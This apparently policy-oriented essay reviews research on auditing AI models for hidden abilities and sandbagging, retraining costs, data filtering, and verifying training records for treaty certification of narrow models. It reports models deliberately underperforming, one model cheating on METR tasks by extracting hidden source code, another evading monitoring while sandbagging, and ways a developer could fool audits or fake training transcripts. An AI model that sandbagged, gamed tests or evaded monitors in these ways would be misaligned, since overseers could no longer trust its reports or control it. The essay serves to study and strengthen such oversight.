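In the experiments so far, everyone knew from the start that the models had something suppressed. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden trait in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) had four teams examine a language model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

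Only one team lacked deeper access, so the result supports such access less strongly than it appears to. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. The game included only one model, which had been altered, so it couldn't test whether teams would raise false alarms about an unaltered model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included honest models as well as models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. Three or four testers at the UK AI Security Institute received five language models and their scores on five sets of tasks, ranging from science questions to hacking exercises. Two models were sandbagging, Cedar on most tasks and Oak only on the hacking exercises. The other three were honest, but the opposing team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing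 double negatives, to mislead the testers.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could read the models' activations, but they could not train the models or use gradients. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. The table shows their estimates, after each phase, of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
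|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switching languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The testers judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when they could fine-tune the models. In the first phase, they wrote that only Cedar was fit to deploy. They reversed that opinion after training on a single worked example sharply raised Cedar's scores. The same method led them to clear Maple, but they also dropped their correct suspicion of Oak. They caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, so the net benefit of fine-tuning was one fewer false alarm.

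The percentages overstate the testers' confidence, since the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model. The sample is also tiny. By a standard calculation, catching one sandbagger out of two is compatible with a true detection rate from about 1% to 99%, and three false alarms out of three are compatible with any true false-alarm rate above 29%. A regulator would learn little by putting such figures into Bayes' rule.

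In the first phase, the testers relied mostly on finding prompts that produced a surprising improvement. This misled them because honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did, sometimes in response to irrelevant text, and Cedar improved less than some honest models. Automated transcript readers did no better. One took Baobab's score of 49.9% on science questions as a sign of careful calibration.

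Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, padded with layers that do nothing so that it appeared bigger. The testers had the original for comparison and knew that the original was honest, yet they ended up 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging. They expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so they mistook ordinary failures for deliberate ones. This should worry makers of large narrow models, because inspectors could make the same mistake about a huge protein model that fails at arithmetic.

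Reading the activations worked better than prompting, but the testers didn't trust it. Their probes, trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, gave raised readings for Cedar on many tasks. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and didn't work on Oak. After the game, when the answers were known, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights, which can disrupt whatever suppresses an ability. Scores rose slightly more on tasks where a model was sandbagging, but the results overlapped too much with honest performance for the method to be useful.

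### When honest models improve too

A single worked example brought out the full hidden ability of both sandbaggers. The testers missed Oak because they ran out of time to train it on a hacking exercise. When the researchers trained it on one afterwards, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised the score by only 13 points, so the gain from training overstated what Oak had been hiding.

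Honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the honest comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% after one example, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Certifiers could prevent such false alarms by testing on fresh tasks where memorised answers don't help. The other two gains are harder to rule out this way, because both models had really become better at the tasks.

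Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. For a narrowness certificate, the ambiguity matters mainly if the certifier wants to accuse a host of hiding something, because a large gain from one example disproves the retraining claim either way. Smaller gains are harder to judge, so a certifier would need to decide in advance how much improvement counts as a general ability.

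Testers also have to train the model on the right task. One science example raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks barely improved its hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training transferred much better, even between abilities locked with different passwords, so how far training spreads seems to depend on how selectively a model underperforms. A tester who trains a supposed protein model on prose and finds no hidden abilities has learned little about whether it can program.

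How easily a model learns a behaviour may tell testers more about whether it was planted than whether the model can learn it at all. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which training changes only a small, randomly chosen share of the weights it would normally adjust. The researchers built five language models with behaviours that appeared only in certain contexts, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, and five controls without them. They couldn't tell the two groups apart using ten prompt attacks. When they trained about 3 to 10% of the adjustable weights, most of the altered models picked up their own hidden behaviour much more readily than the controls did. When they trained too many weights, the controls learned the behaviour too, and the difference disappeared.

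The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. When training could change only 5% of the adjustable weights, this behaviour reached 64% of the level that full training produced. The figure was 0% for two behaviours the model wasn't known to have. The results leave an important gap for certifying narrowness, because Kane and colleagues tested tendencies that the models were already capable of showing, and a certifier needs to know about abilities. They also didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

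### When more access did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a much larger scale than games with human testers allow. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russian interests. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which gave the model many varied pieces of raw text to continue without the usual chat format.

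Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best prompting tools. One tool that steered models towards honesty cut the agent's success to 22.3%, because the steered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results show that access to activations is of little use to an investigator who can't interpret them, but not that prompts are enough. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right, and every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Several of the behaviours, including flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation, which a deliberately hidden ability would not. None of the 13 sets of tools included fine-tuning, and a stronger agent might make better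 use of the tools it had.

In Lamerton and Roger (2026), *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors who could only query the model found nothing unless they knew whom it secretly served. An AI monitor that read the training data flagged planted examples, but less precisely when they were mixed with more harmless data.

The table compares the main methods. Most of these studies can't say how often a method would accuse an honest developer.

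| Study | Prompting | Reading or editing activations | Fine-tuning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Recovered most hidden ability, often from one example | Not measured |
| *The Elicitation Game* | Worked, but not on code | Steering failed | Worked, including on code | Not measured |
| Che and colleagues | Weaker than fine-tuning on most models | Success tended to rise and fall with that of prompts | Matched or beat the best prompt on 64 of 65 models | Not measured |
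| Le and colleagues | Not compared | Recovered 94–101% on eleven locked models; failed on a circuit-broken one | About the same on the eleven | No blinded test |
| Taylor and colleagues | Misled the testers | Probes flagged Cedar but not Oak | One example brought out both sandbaggers' ability | 3 of 3 honest models before training, 2 of 3 after |
| Kane and colleagues | Ten attacks failed to separate altered models from controls | Not tested | Separated them when it changed few weights | Controls also learned when it changed many |
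| Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | Below the best prompting tools; helped on some models | Not tested | Not measured |

### Carrying the results over to a scientific model

Nobody in these experiments hid a general ability inside a model presented as a scientific one, so a certifier has to extrapolate from the results. A common objection is that researchers planted most of the traits, and a lock trained into a finished model may be simpler than whatever suppresses an ability naturally, and so easier to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with a toy model of 18 million weights. When they trained the lock in from the start, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, but still only a few.

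The objection is weaker under a moratorium, where the main worry is a host who hides an ability on purpose. Taylor and colleagues say their models represent a malicious developer better than accidental sandbagging. But a real host might have far more time and money than a research team, and could prepare the model to resist fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't test models prepared this way. Che and colleagues tested some methods designed to resist fine-tuning, with the poor results described above, but only on one model with 8 billion weights.

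A specialised model may also be unable to tell that it is being tested. A network that has seen only protein sequences, for example, cannot recognise signs of an inspection. It could still have a planted switch, though. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their sandbagging models had learned something like a reflex, with no deeper representation of themselves as underperforming. A host could train a similar reflex into a general model and pass it off as a scientific one.

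The best evidence from non-language models comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They also made 24 copies with one planted fault each, such as a risk factor that lowered the predicted risk when it should have raised it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times. It could query them but, in the main experiment, could not see their internals.

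GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. Its three misses were all on the smallest reversal. A program written to look for those kinds of fault found all 24. When the researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of the networks, its description of what those networks computed barely improved. False alarms were again its main weakness. It listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on unaltered models, and 60% of all the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described real features that were too small to qualify.

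Black-box access worked so well partly because these models are simple to explore. They take 25 inputs, and even the rarest planted fault changed the prediction for about 1% of patients. A protein model might take a chain of 100 amino acids, each of 20 kinds, which allows more than 10¹³⁰ sequences, and a secret trigger could be just one of them. GPT-6 Astra also knew which three kinds of fault to report, and it was looking for errors in the model's declared task, whereas a certifier is looking for an undeclared second task. A stroke model that can only return one number could hardly have a second task, so a certifier may learn more from the output format of such models than from any audit.

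Several of the methods that testers tried on language models do not work on a model that reads only protein sequences. Testers cannot ask it about its objectives, reword a request, look for suspicious reasoning in its answers, or use probes trained on honest and dishonest statements. If a supposed protein model responds to any of these methods as a language model would, that alone is evidence against the claim that it is narrow.

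Fine-tuning carries over best, because it needs only inputs and desired outputs. But a model whose entire vocabulary is amino acids cannot take in or produce English sentences. Testers would have to add new input and output layers and train them on more than a single example, possibly many thousands. If the model then wrote passable English, it could have learned to do so from that training.

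## What training records and retraining experiments show

When testers train a supposed protein model on English until it writes English, they have to decide whether it already had that ability or learned it from their training. If it already had the ability, it was never narrow. Otherwise, they have only learned how much training it needs to write English, which may be so much that the certificate can stand.

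They can compare the model with a control. They take an untrained model of the same size and design, with its weights still set at random, give it the same lessons, and count how much data it needs to reach the same level:

cost ratio = data the submitted model needs / data the untrained model needs

A ratio near 1 means that the submitted model had no head start, while a ratio of 0.01 means that something already in its weights gave it a large one. To identify what that was, testers need to know how the model was made, and training records help them find out.

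### Head starts that nobody planned

A model can have a large head start in learning a skill it was not trained on. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on chess, the board game Othello, written formulas for molecules, nested brackets and web text, but withheld training on particular skills. One of the withheld chess skills was getting out of check. The models still read whole games, but their predictions did not count in training when the player to move was in check, which is the case in about 7% of positions.

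Marosi and Antal counted data in tokens, the units a model reads, such as word fragments or single chess moves. When they restored the missing training data, the chess models that had progressed furthest learned to escape check with less than 1% of the tokens an untrained model needed. Including tokens from a warm-up period that contained none of that data raised the figure to between 3.1% and 7.5%. Nobody had hidden anything in these models, so a certifier who treated a low ratio as proof of concealment would wrongly accuse an honest host.

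The head start came from ordinary positions, where models learned which replies to check were good. Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check occurs. At the first check of an unfamiliar game, these models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies 65 to 68% of the time, compared with 68 to 71% for fully trained models. Models that weren't corrected on checks mostly lacked the rule that they must respond to check. One such model, which had encountered checks in training, put about half its probability on moves that ignored the threat.

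Marosi and Antal tested whether a trained network simply learns everything faster. They shuffled the labels of the moves, which created a meaningless rule that was as hard for an untrained model to learn as the real one. The trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the shuffled rule as the real one, so much of the saving was specific to real chess. They found the same pattern with facts. A language model with 7 billion weights, trained without the lessons on capital cities, needed 12 times as much data to learn shuffled capitals as true ones, while an untrained model needed only 1.3 times as much.

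Certifiers could copy this control by training a submitted model on true facts and on shuffled ones. If the model has no knowledge of the world, the two sets should be about equally hard for it to learn. The method requires a model that can already process text, since a protein model with newly attached input layers would first have to learn to do so.

Test scores were a poor guide to retraining costs. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of runs that started from models scoring near the bottom on the withheld skill. The starting score put only 53% of the pairs in the right order of cost, barely better than tossing a coin. They did much better, at 85%, by asking how well a model of the same size would perform if it had received the lessons and made the same general progress. Each unit by which that reference model's log-odds rose cut the cost about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold for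 molecules. (Going from a 50% to a 73% probability of the right answer is one unit.)

Two models that both score zero on programming may differ enormously in how much training they need to learn it, which weakens black-box evidence for the retraining claim. The better predictor requires a reference model, which testers can build only if they have the training data or something very like it. The result also suggests that certificates should expire, because as a model makes progress on permitted data, it needs less training to learn a related skill that it lacks.

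### Abilities left out and abilities removed

A developer can prevent an ability by leaving the relevant data out of training, or train the ability in and then try to remove it. The two models may get the same scores, but they behave differently under further training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biology with dangerous uses, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters discarded 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the filtered subject, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately.

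The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose knowledge had been suppressed after their initial training. Earlier suppression methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the better suppression methods, but this fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

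Based on that last comparison, testers can reveal an ability with little risk of teaching it by training the model on something else and seeing whether the ability comes back. Marosi and Antal found the same difference in chess. They used a standard unlearning method on models that had learned to escape check, to remove that skill. Within 12 steps of resumed training without any lessons on check, the models again put 81 to 91% of the relevant probability on legal escapes. The figure moved by less than 3 percentage points for models that had never had those lessons.

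When the lessons were restored, the never-taught chess models needed 5 to 20 times as much data as models that started from the same level but had once had the skill. The gap was much less clear for grammar in web text, partly because the removal methods hadn't fully worked. There, the never-taught models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as much data. If these results carry over, a certifier could expect roughly the following patterns.

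| Test | Ability removed or hidden | Never taught, but trained on related material | No related training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining cost compared with an untrained model | Very low | Low | About the same |
| Brief training on unrelated data | Ability may return | Little change | Little change |
| Real lessons compared with shuffled ones | Real ones much cheaper | Real ones cheaper | About the same |

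If a host prepared a hidden ability to survive these tests, the results in the first two columns could be hard to tell apart. Testers would then have to rely on the training records to determine which kind of model it was.

How a developer filtered the data also matters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They either discarded whole medical documents or blanked out medical words and phrases wherever they occurred. For their largest model, discarding documents reduced medical performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Blanking out words and phrases reduced it to that of an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation.

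Filtering by phrase, the more thorough method, also had a longer-lasting effect. Models filtered this way needed 13 times as much medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model treated with an unlearning method did. Models filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as much. An inspector who reads that a host "removed all general text" should therefore ask whether it removed documents or passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from fragments quoted in English documents. A model could learn some English in the same way from the notes and abstracts attached to a protein database.

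Filtering a subject out of the training data may not be the most durable method. *DETER* (2026) describes a technique that actively suppresses a subject during the main training run. In its tests on medical knowledge, the suppressed models needed substantially more fine-tuning to recover that knowledge than filtered ones did. A host that wanted a secure exemption could use something similar, although the suppression also damaged medical ability beyond the documents it targeted.

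O'Brien and colleagues stopped their attacks at 10,000 steps, so the resistance they measured is a minimum. They concede that this is not much training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used 0.055% as many tokens as the original training. Marosi and Antal far more extensively retrained a 7-billion-weight model that had seen only 3% of the usual amount of Rust, a programming language. Before retraining, 18% of its attempts at Rust functions compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. After more training on unfiltered data, equal to 13% of the original run, the figures were 37% and 41%.

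O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be a bigger obstacle than computation. The biology collection they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on datasets and tests, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That obstacle gives little assurance to someone certifying a narrow model, because broadening a protein model would take ordinary prose and computer code, which are among the easiest training data to find.

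The filtered models still did well on questions about the missing subject when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Circuit breaking made this harder, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. Even with many subjects filtered out of its training data, a language model is still a general model that can look things up. Records showing that a host filtered its data subject by subject therefore cannot support a narrowness certificate, however well the filters worked.

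### Biological models with missing data

Some developers of specialised models have already excluded certain training data as a safeguard. Evo 2 is a DNA model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs, the units of the genetic code. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Evo 2's developers left out viruses that can infect human cells, which weakened the model's performance on human viruses. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins, with a similar effect and little loss elsewhere.

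Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how durable such gaps are. The team, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Excluding viral proteins made the models worse at them, especially the larger models, and left other performance almost unchanged. Fine-tuning then restored almost all of the lost performance, at a computing cost of at most about $80 for the largest model.

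The recovery that used the most compute took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A host could run it 400 times before reaching 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI's treaty requires the host to notify anyone.

This experiment shows unusually clearly what retraining restored, because the researchers had an unfiltered twin of each model. Without a twin, testers can show that fine-tuning improved a model but can't tell how much of the gap it closed. For example, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 and recovered some of the predictive ability it lacked because of data exclusion. On one test the fine-tuned model did only a little better than guessing, and nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its developers had left no data out.

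Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also studied Evo 2. Less than an hour of fine-tuning on a single chip restored its ability to predict sequences closely related to the retraining material, but helped much less with distantly related ones. Some of the ability was present even before fine-tuning, since simple probes of the model's activations predicted the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained without the exclusion.

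These abilities are weak in absolute terms. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, puts the model's correlation with measured mutation effects at around 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. Probes also raise again the question of whether a test reveals an ability or teaches it, because a probe learns from labelled examples. Marosi and Antal addressed this by comparing their results with those of the same probes fitted to a random network, and a certifier should do the same.

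The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Rathi and Radford found that bigger language models needed a smaller share of their original training data to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that bigger protein models needed a larger share. Maiwald's team explains that bigger models learn faster from each example but start further behind models of the same size trained on unfiltered data. In their experiments, the second effect was larger, so $80 may not be enough for a protein model a thousand times larger.

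All of these experiments restored abilities close to those the model already had, since viral proteins are still proteins. None of them taught a protein model to write English or reason about law. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that more retraining is needed the further a new task is from what the model already does, and English is very different from amino acid sequences. A model trained only on proteins should therefore have little or no head start in learning English, but this is an extrapolation that a certifier would want to check by measurement.

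### A budget for the retraining claim

Anyone with enough computation can teach English to a large enough network by overwriting whatever was there. The retraining claim therefore makes sense only with a stated limit on computation, and the amount needed to train a model from scratch is a natural starting point.

The usual estimate is six operations for each weight and each token. A small English model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. MIRI's treaty would let anyone train that model without asking, so it would be odd to refuse a certificate because a protein model could be brought to the same level for the same price. O'Brien and colleagues' models, at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, would need advance notice. If a supposedly narrow model could reach their level with 1% of that computation, its owner could carry out the conversion without telling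 anyone. More generally,

conversion cost = cost ratio × cost of training a comparable general model from nothing

For a general model that would take 10²⁴ FLOP to train, any ratio below 0.01 puts the conversion under the reporting line, which gives a certifier a reason to set the threshold at 0.01.

Measuring the ratio at that size would be awkward because testers would have to train the untrained control until it became a capable general model, which is what the treaty is meant to prevent. They could instead stop at a modest level, such as simple English, or run the comparison on smaller models and extrapolate. Marosi and Antal provide some support for extrapolating. They fitted the relation between general progress and the amount of retraining needed to models with up to 431 million weights. For models with 7 billion weights, the amount needed was 0.28 to 1.45 times what the fit predicted.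 An error of that size matters little when the ratio is 0.0001, but it could decide the outcome when the ratio is 0.01.

The host may be best placed to find the lowest conversion cost. OpenAI tried this on its own open-weight model, using a method that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2025. As Wei and colleagues describe it, the tester fine-tunes a model with ample computation to estimate the most knowledge that anybody could add. OpenAI had the weights and its own training methods, so its estimate should be closer to the true maximum than an outsider's. O'Brien and colleagues point out that attacks like theirs can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the result, so OpenAI's estimate still isn't a strict upper bound. A host applying for an exemption also has an incentive to fine-tune its model badly, so inspectors would have to choose the data themselves and either watch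 the training or repeat it.

### Checking whether the records are true

Much of this reasoning depends on knowing what the model was trained on, and the host supplies that information. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers often cannot verify what they learn about models. A host with a general model could give testers a dataset of only protein sequences that was never used to train it.

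Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose ways to tie the records to the weights. The host submits a *training transcript* containing the data in the order the model saw them, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. An inspector could repeat the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original. Small variations in how chips carry out the arithmetic also mean that two honest runs never end with exactly the same weights. So the inspector starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and measures the mismatch:

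mismatch = distance between the repeated and reported checkpoints / average distance the two runs moved

If the host reported a training segment accurately, the test gives a small number. This is the strongest of these tests, but it takes so much compute that inspectors can run it on only a few segments. It also requires hardware that can reproduce the host's training.

To screen every segment cheaply, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen:

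memorisation of an example = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

In experiments on language models, average memorisation of each batch of data peaked at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on it. If a host invents a checkpoint or skips much of the data it declared, the peak is missing or weaker. Checking 1% of the data this way and running the other new tests takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, plus extra compute for repeating any segments of the training.

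The simplest way to fake a narrow model's history is to leave out the beginning. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer who trains a model first on a private collection and then on the approved data, but shows inspectors only the second stage. If the approved data were proteins, the result would be a general model relabelled as a narrow one, which is what a certifier most needs to catch. Every segment of the training transcript would still pass if inspectors reran it.

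Choi and colleagues close this gap by fixing the starting weights. The host computes a hash of the training data, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single item. The hash and a small random number determine both the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so the host can't choose starting weights that already contain English. An inspector can recompute the starting weights. If the host joins the end of one run to the beginning of another, the weights change abruptly at the join, and the model after it shows no memory of the data before it.

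The procedure has to be in place before the first training step, because nobody can add a certified starting point later. For existing models, testers would have to rely on weaker evidence. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model creates its data during training, so nobody can compute a hash of it in advance. That is a serious omission for a treaty meant to exempt self-driving vehicles, whose makers may well use reinforcement learning.

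Undeclared data are harder to catch. The memorisation test works only on examples the inspector has, and a dishonest host won't supply the forbidden ones. Choi and colleagues simulated this by adding computer code to one of the 18 segments of a training run, in an amount equal to 5% of that segment's data. The memorisation test did not detect the code, but the weights had moved unusually far during the segment, and repeating the segment exposed the mismatch. A host could avoid the unusual weight movement by removing an equal amount of declared data, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest addition to a few segments.

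The chance of finding the material by repeating random training segments is calculated the same way as for testers who draw random tasks, so it depends on how widely the host spreads the material. If 10% of segments are affected, repeating 29 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one affected segment. If the host puts all the material into one segment out of 1,000, inspectors have to repeat 950 for the same chance, unless the weights reveal which segment it is.

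Even a small share of the training data can matter. *Protein Set Transformer* rates its model of viral genomes a low biosecurity risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. Rust made up about the same share of Marosi and Antal's web text, and 45% of the unfiltered model's attempts at Rust functions compiled. The comparison is loose, because that model had presumably learned a good deal from other programming languages. But in chess, where Marosi and Antal could control the amount exactly, keeping just 3% of the lessons reduced the retraining needed later to a quarter. An inspector who finds a little English in a protein collection therefore can't dismiss it just because the amount is small.

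*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking the training that a state has declared from checking that it has done no other training. For the first task, it lists as an unsolved problem code and data designed to fool checks that re-run only part of the training. For the second, it considers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, but a host could restore a missing ability with far less computing. A training transcript ends at the checkpoint the inspectors certify, so it can't show what the host does to the model afterwards.

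Article IV of MIRI's treaty would already let inspectors obtain most of what goes into a training transcript. But it doesn't require the host to commit to its data, the data's order and the starting weights before training begins. Without that commitment, a host could start from a general model and still present an accurate record of everything that came afterwards.

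## What access outside testers have received

Outside testers today mostly get whatever access a company agrees to give them. Companies have let them query models before release, read the models' written reasoning and, more recently, study internal documents and question staff. Companies have rarely, if ever, let them fine-tune an unreleased model or examine its weights. By comparison, Article IV of MIRI's treaty would give inspectors a host's training code and supervised access to its data.

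Four organisations do much of this work: the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test general models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, so their record is better evidence of how much access hosts will grant than of how well anyone can check that a model is narrow.

### Testing the models

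*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside testing at the start of 2026. Most testers had the same access as any customer. A few had more, which, as far as its authors knew, consisted of queries through an interface, some internal documents, the model's reasoning, versions trained without refusals, one staff interview and written assurances from the company. The list does not include access to weights, activations or fine-tuning. Several authors worked at METR or Apollo Research, so they would probably have known if either had received deeper access.

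In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under fairly generous conditions of this kind. OpenAI provided the finished model and a "railfree" version, both through an interface, along with the raw text of the model's reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

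METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were discarded (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

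A certifier would not have to choose between those figures, because a supposed protein model that completed even one such task would fail certification. If the model failed every task, testers would have the harder job of deciding whether it had been trying, and they may not be able to tell from its written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Raw reasoning was the closest thing to internal evidence that METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it seems to be becoming less informative.

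Models can also work out who is testing them. In April 2026, AISI described placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Testers learn more when safeguards are off. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and had the models try to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. AISI notes that the results do not describe the models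 the public uses, which have safeguards on.

By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, 12 successes in 12 runs put the success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. If all 12 runs had failed, the success rate could still have been as high as 22%. If the safeguards had been on, AISI might also have been unable to tell whether the model was refusing or lacked the ability.

Even query access can be unreliable. Brundage and colleagues list very low query limits, updates that invalidate earlier results, and providers that, when overloaded, swap in weaker or compressed models without telling testers. Such a swap violates the identity condition even if nobody meant to deceive. An early tool, stampr-AI, checks through a model's interface whether the model's "fingerprint" has changed. Companies often decline to promise that they won't train on the test questions, and such training could spoil later tests.

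In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also assessed the safety of each other's models, which Brundage and colleagues count among the promising early developments. A rival laboratory has the computing power and specialist staff that most outside testers lack. But companies would be especially reluctant to show a rival their weights or training methods, so this kind of testing may be hard to extend beyond queries.

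Outside testers have been able to fine-tune models freely when the developer published the weights. This let researchers retrain Evo 2, a DNA model, without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations. The three done without company involvement were all on Chinese models. Testers can examine published models most thoroughly, but a host trying to keep a forbidden general model would have little reason to publish it.

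### Documents, records and staff

Some companies have been more willing to share internal documents than model weights. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It also shared a draft of its internal review of that report, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company answered more than two dozen questions. That report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability.

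METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended this approach to four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation highly robust. Testing internal models matters for a moratorium because a host could submit a narrow model for certification and keep a general one for its own use.

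METR did a more thorough review at Anthropic later in the year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is roughly 1,100 hours, compared with 240 for the testers in AISI's auditing game. The METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI.

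METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Estimating that rate requires company records more than weights, and Bot Mutiny does not mention fine-tuning or examining activations. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, described the access Anthropic was granting in October as equivalent to an employee's. Such access need not include the weights, since a company can keep those from most of its staff.

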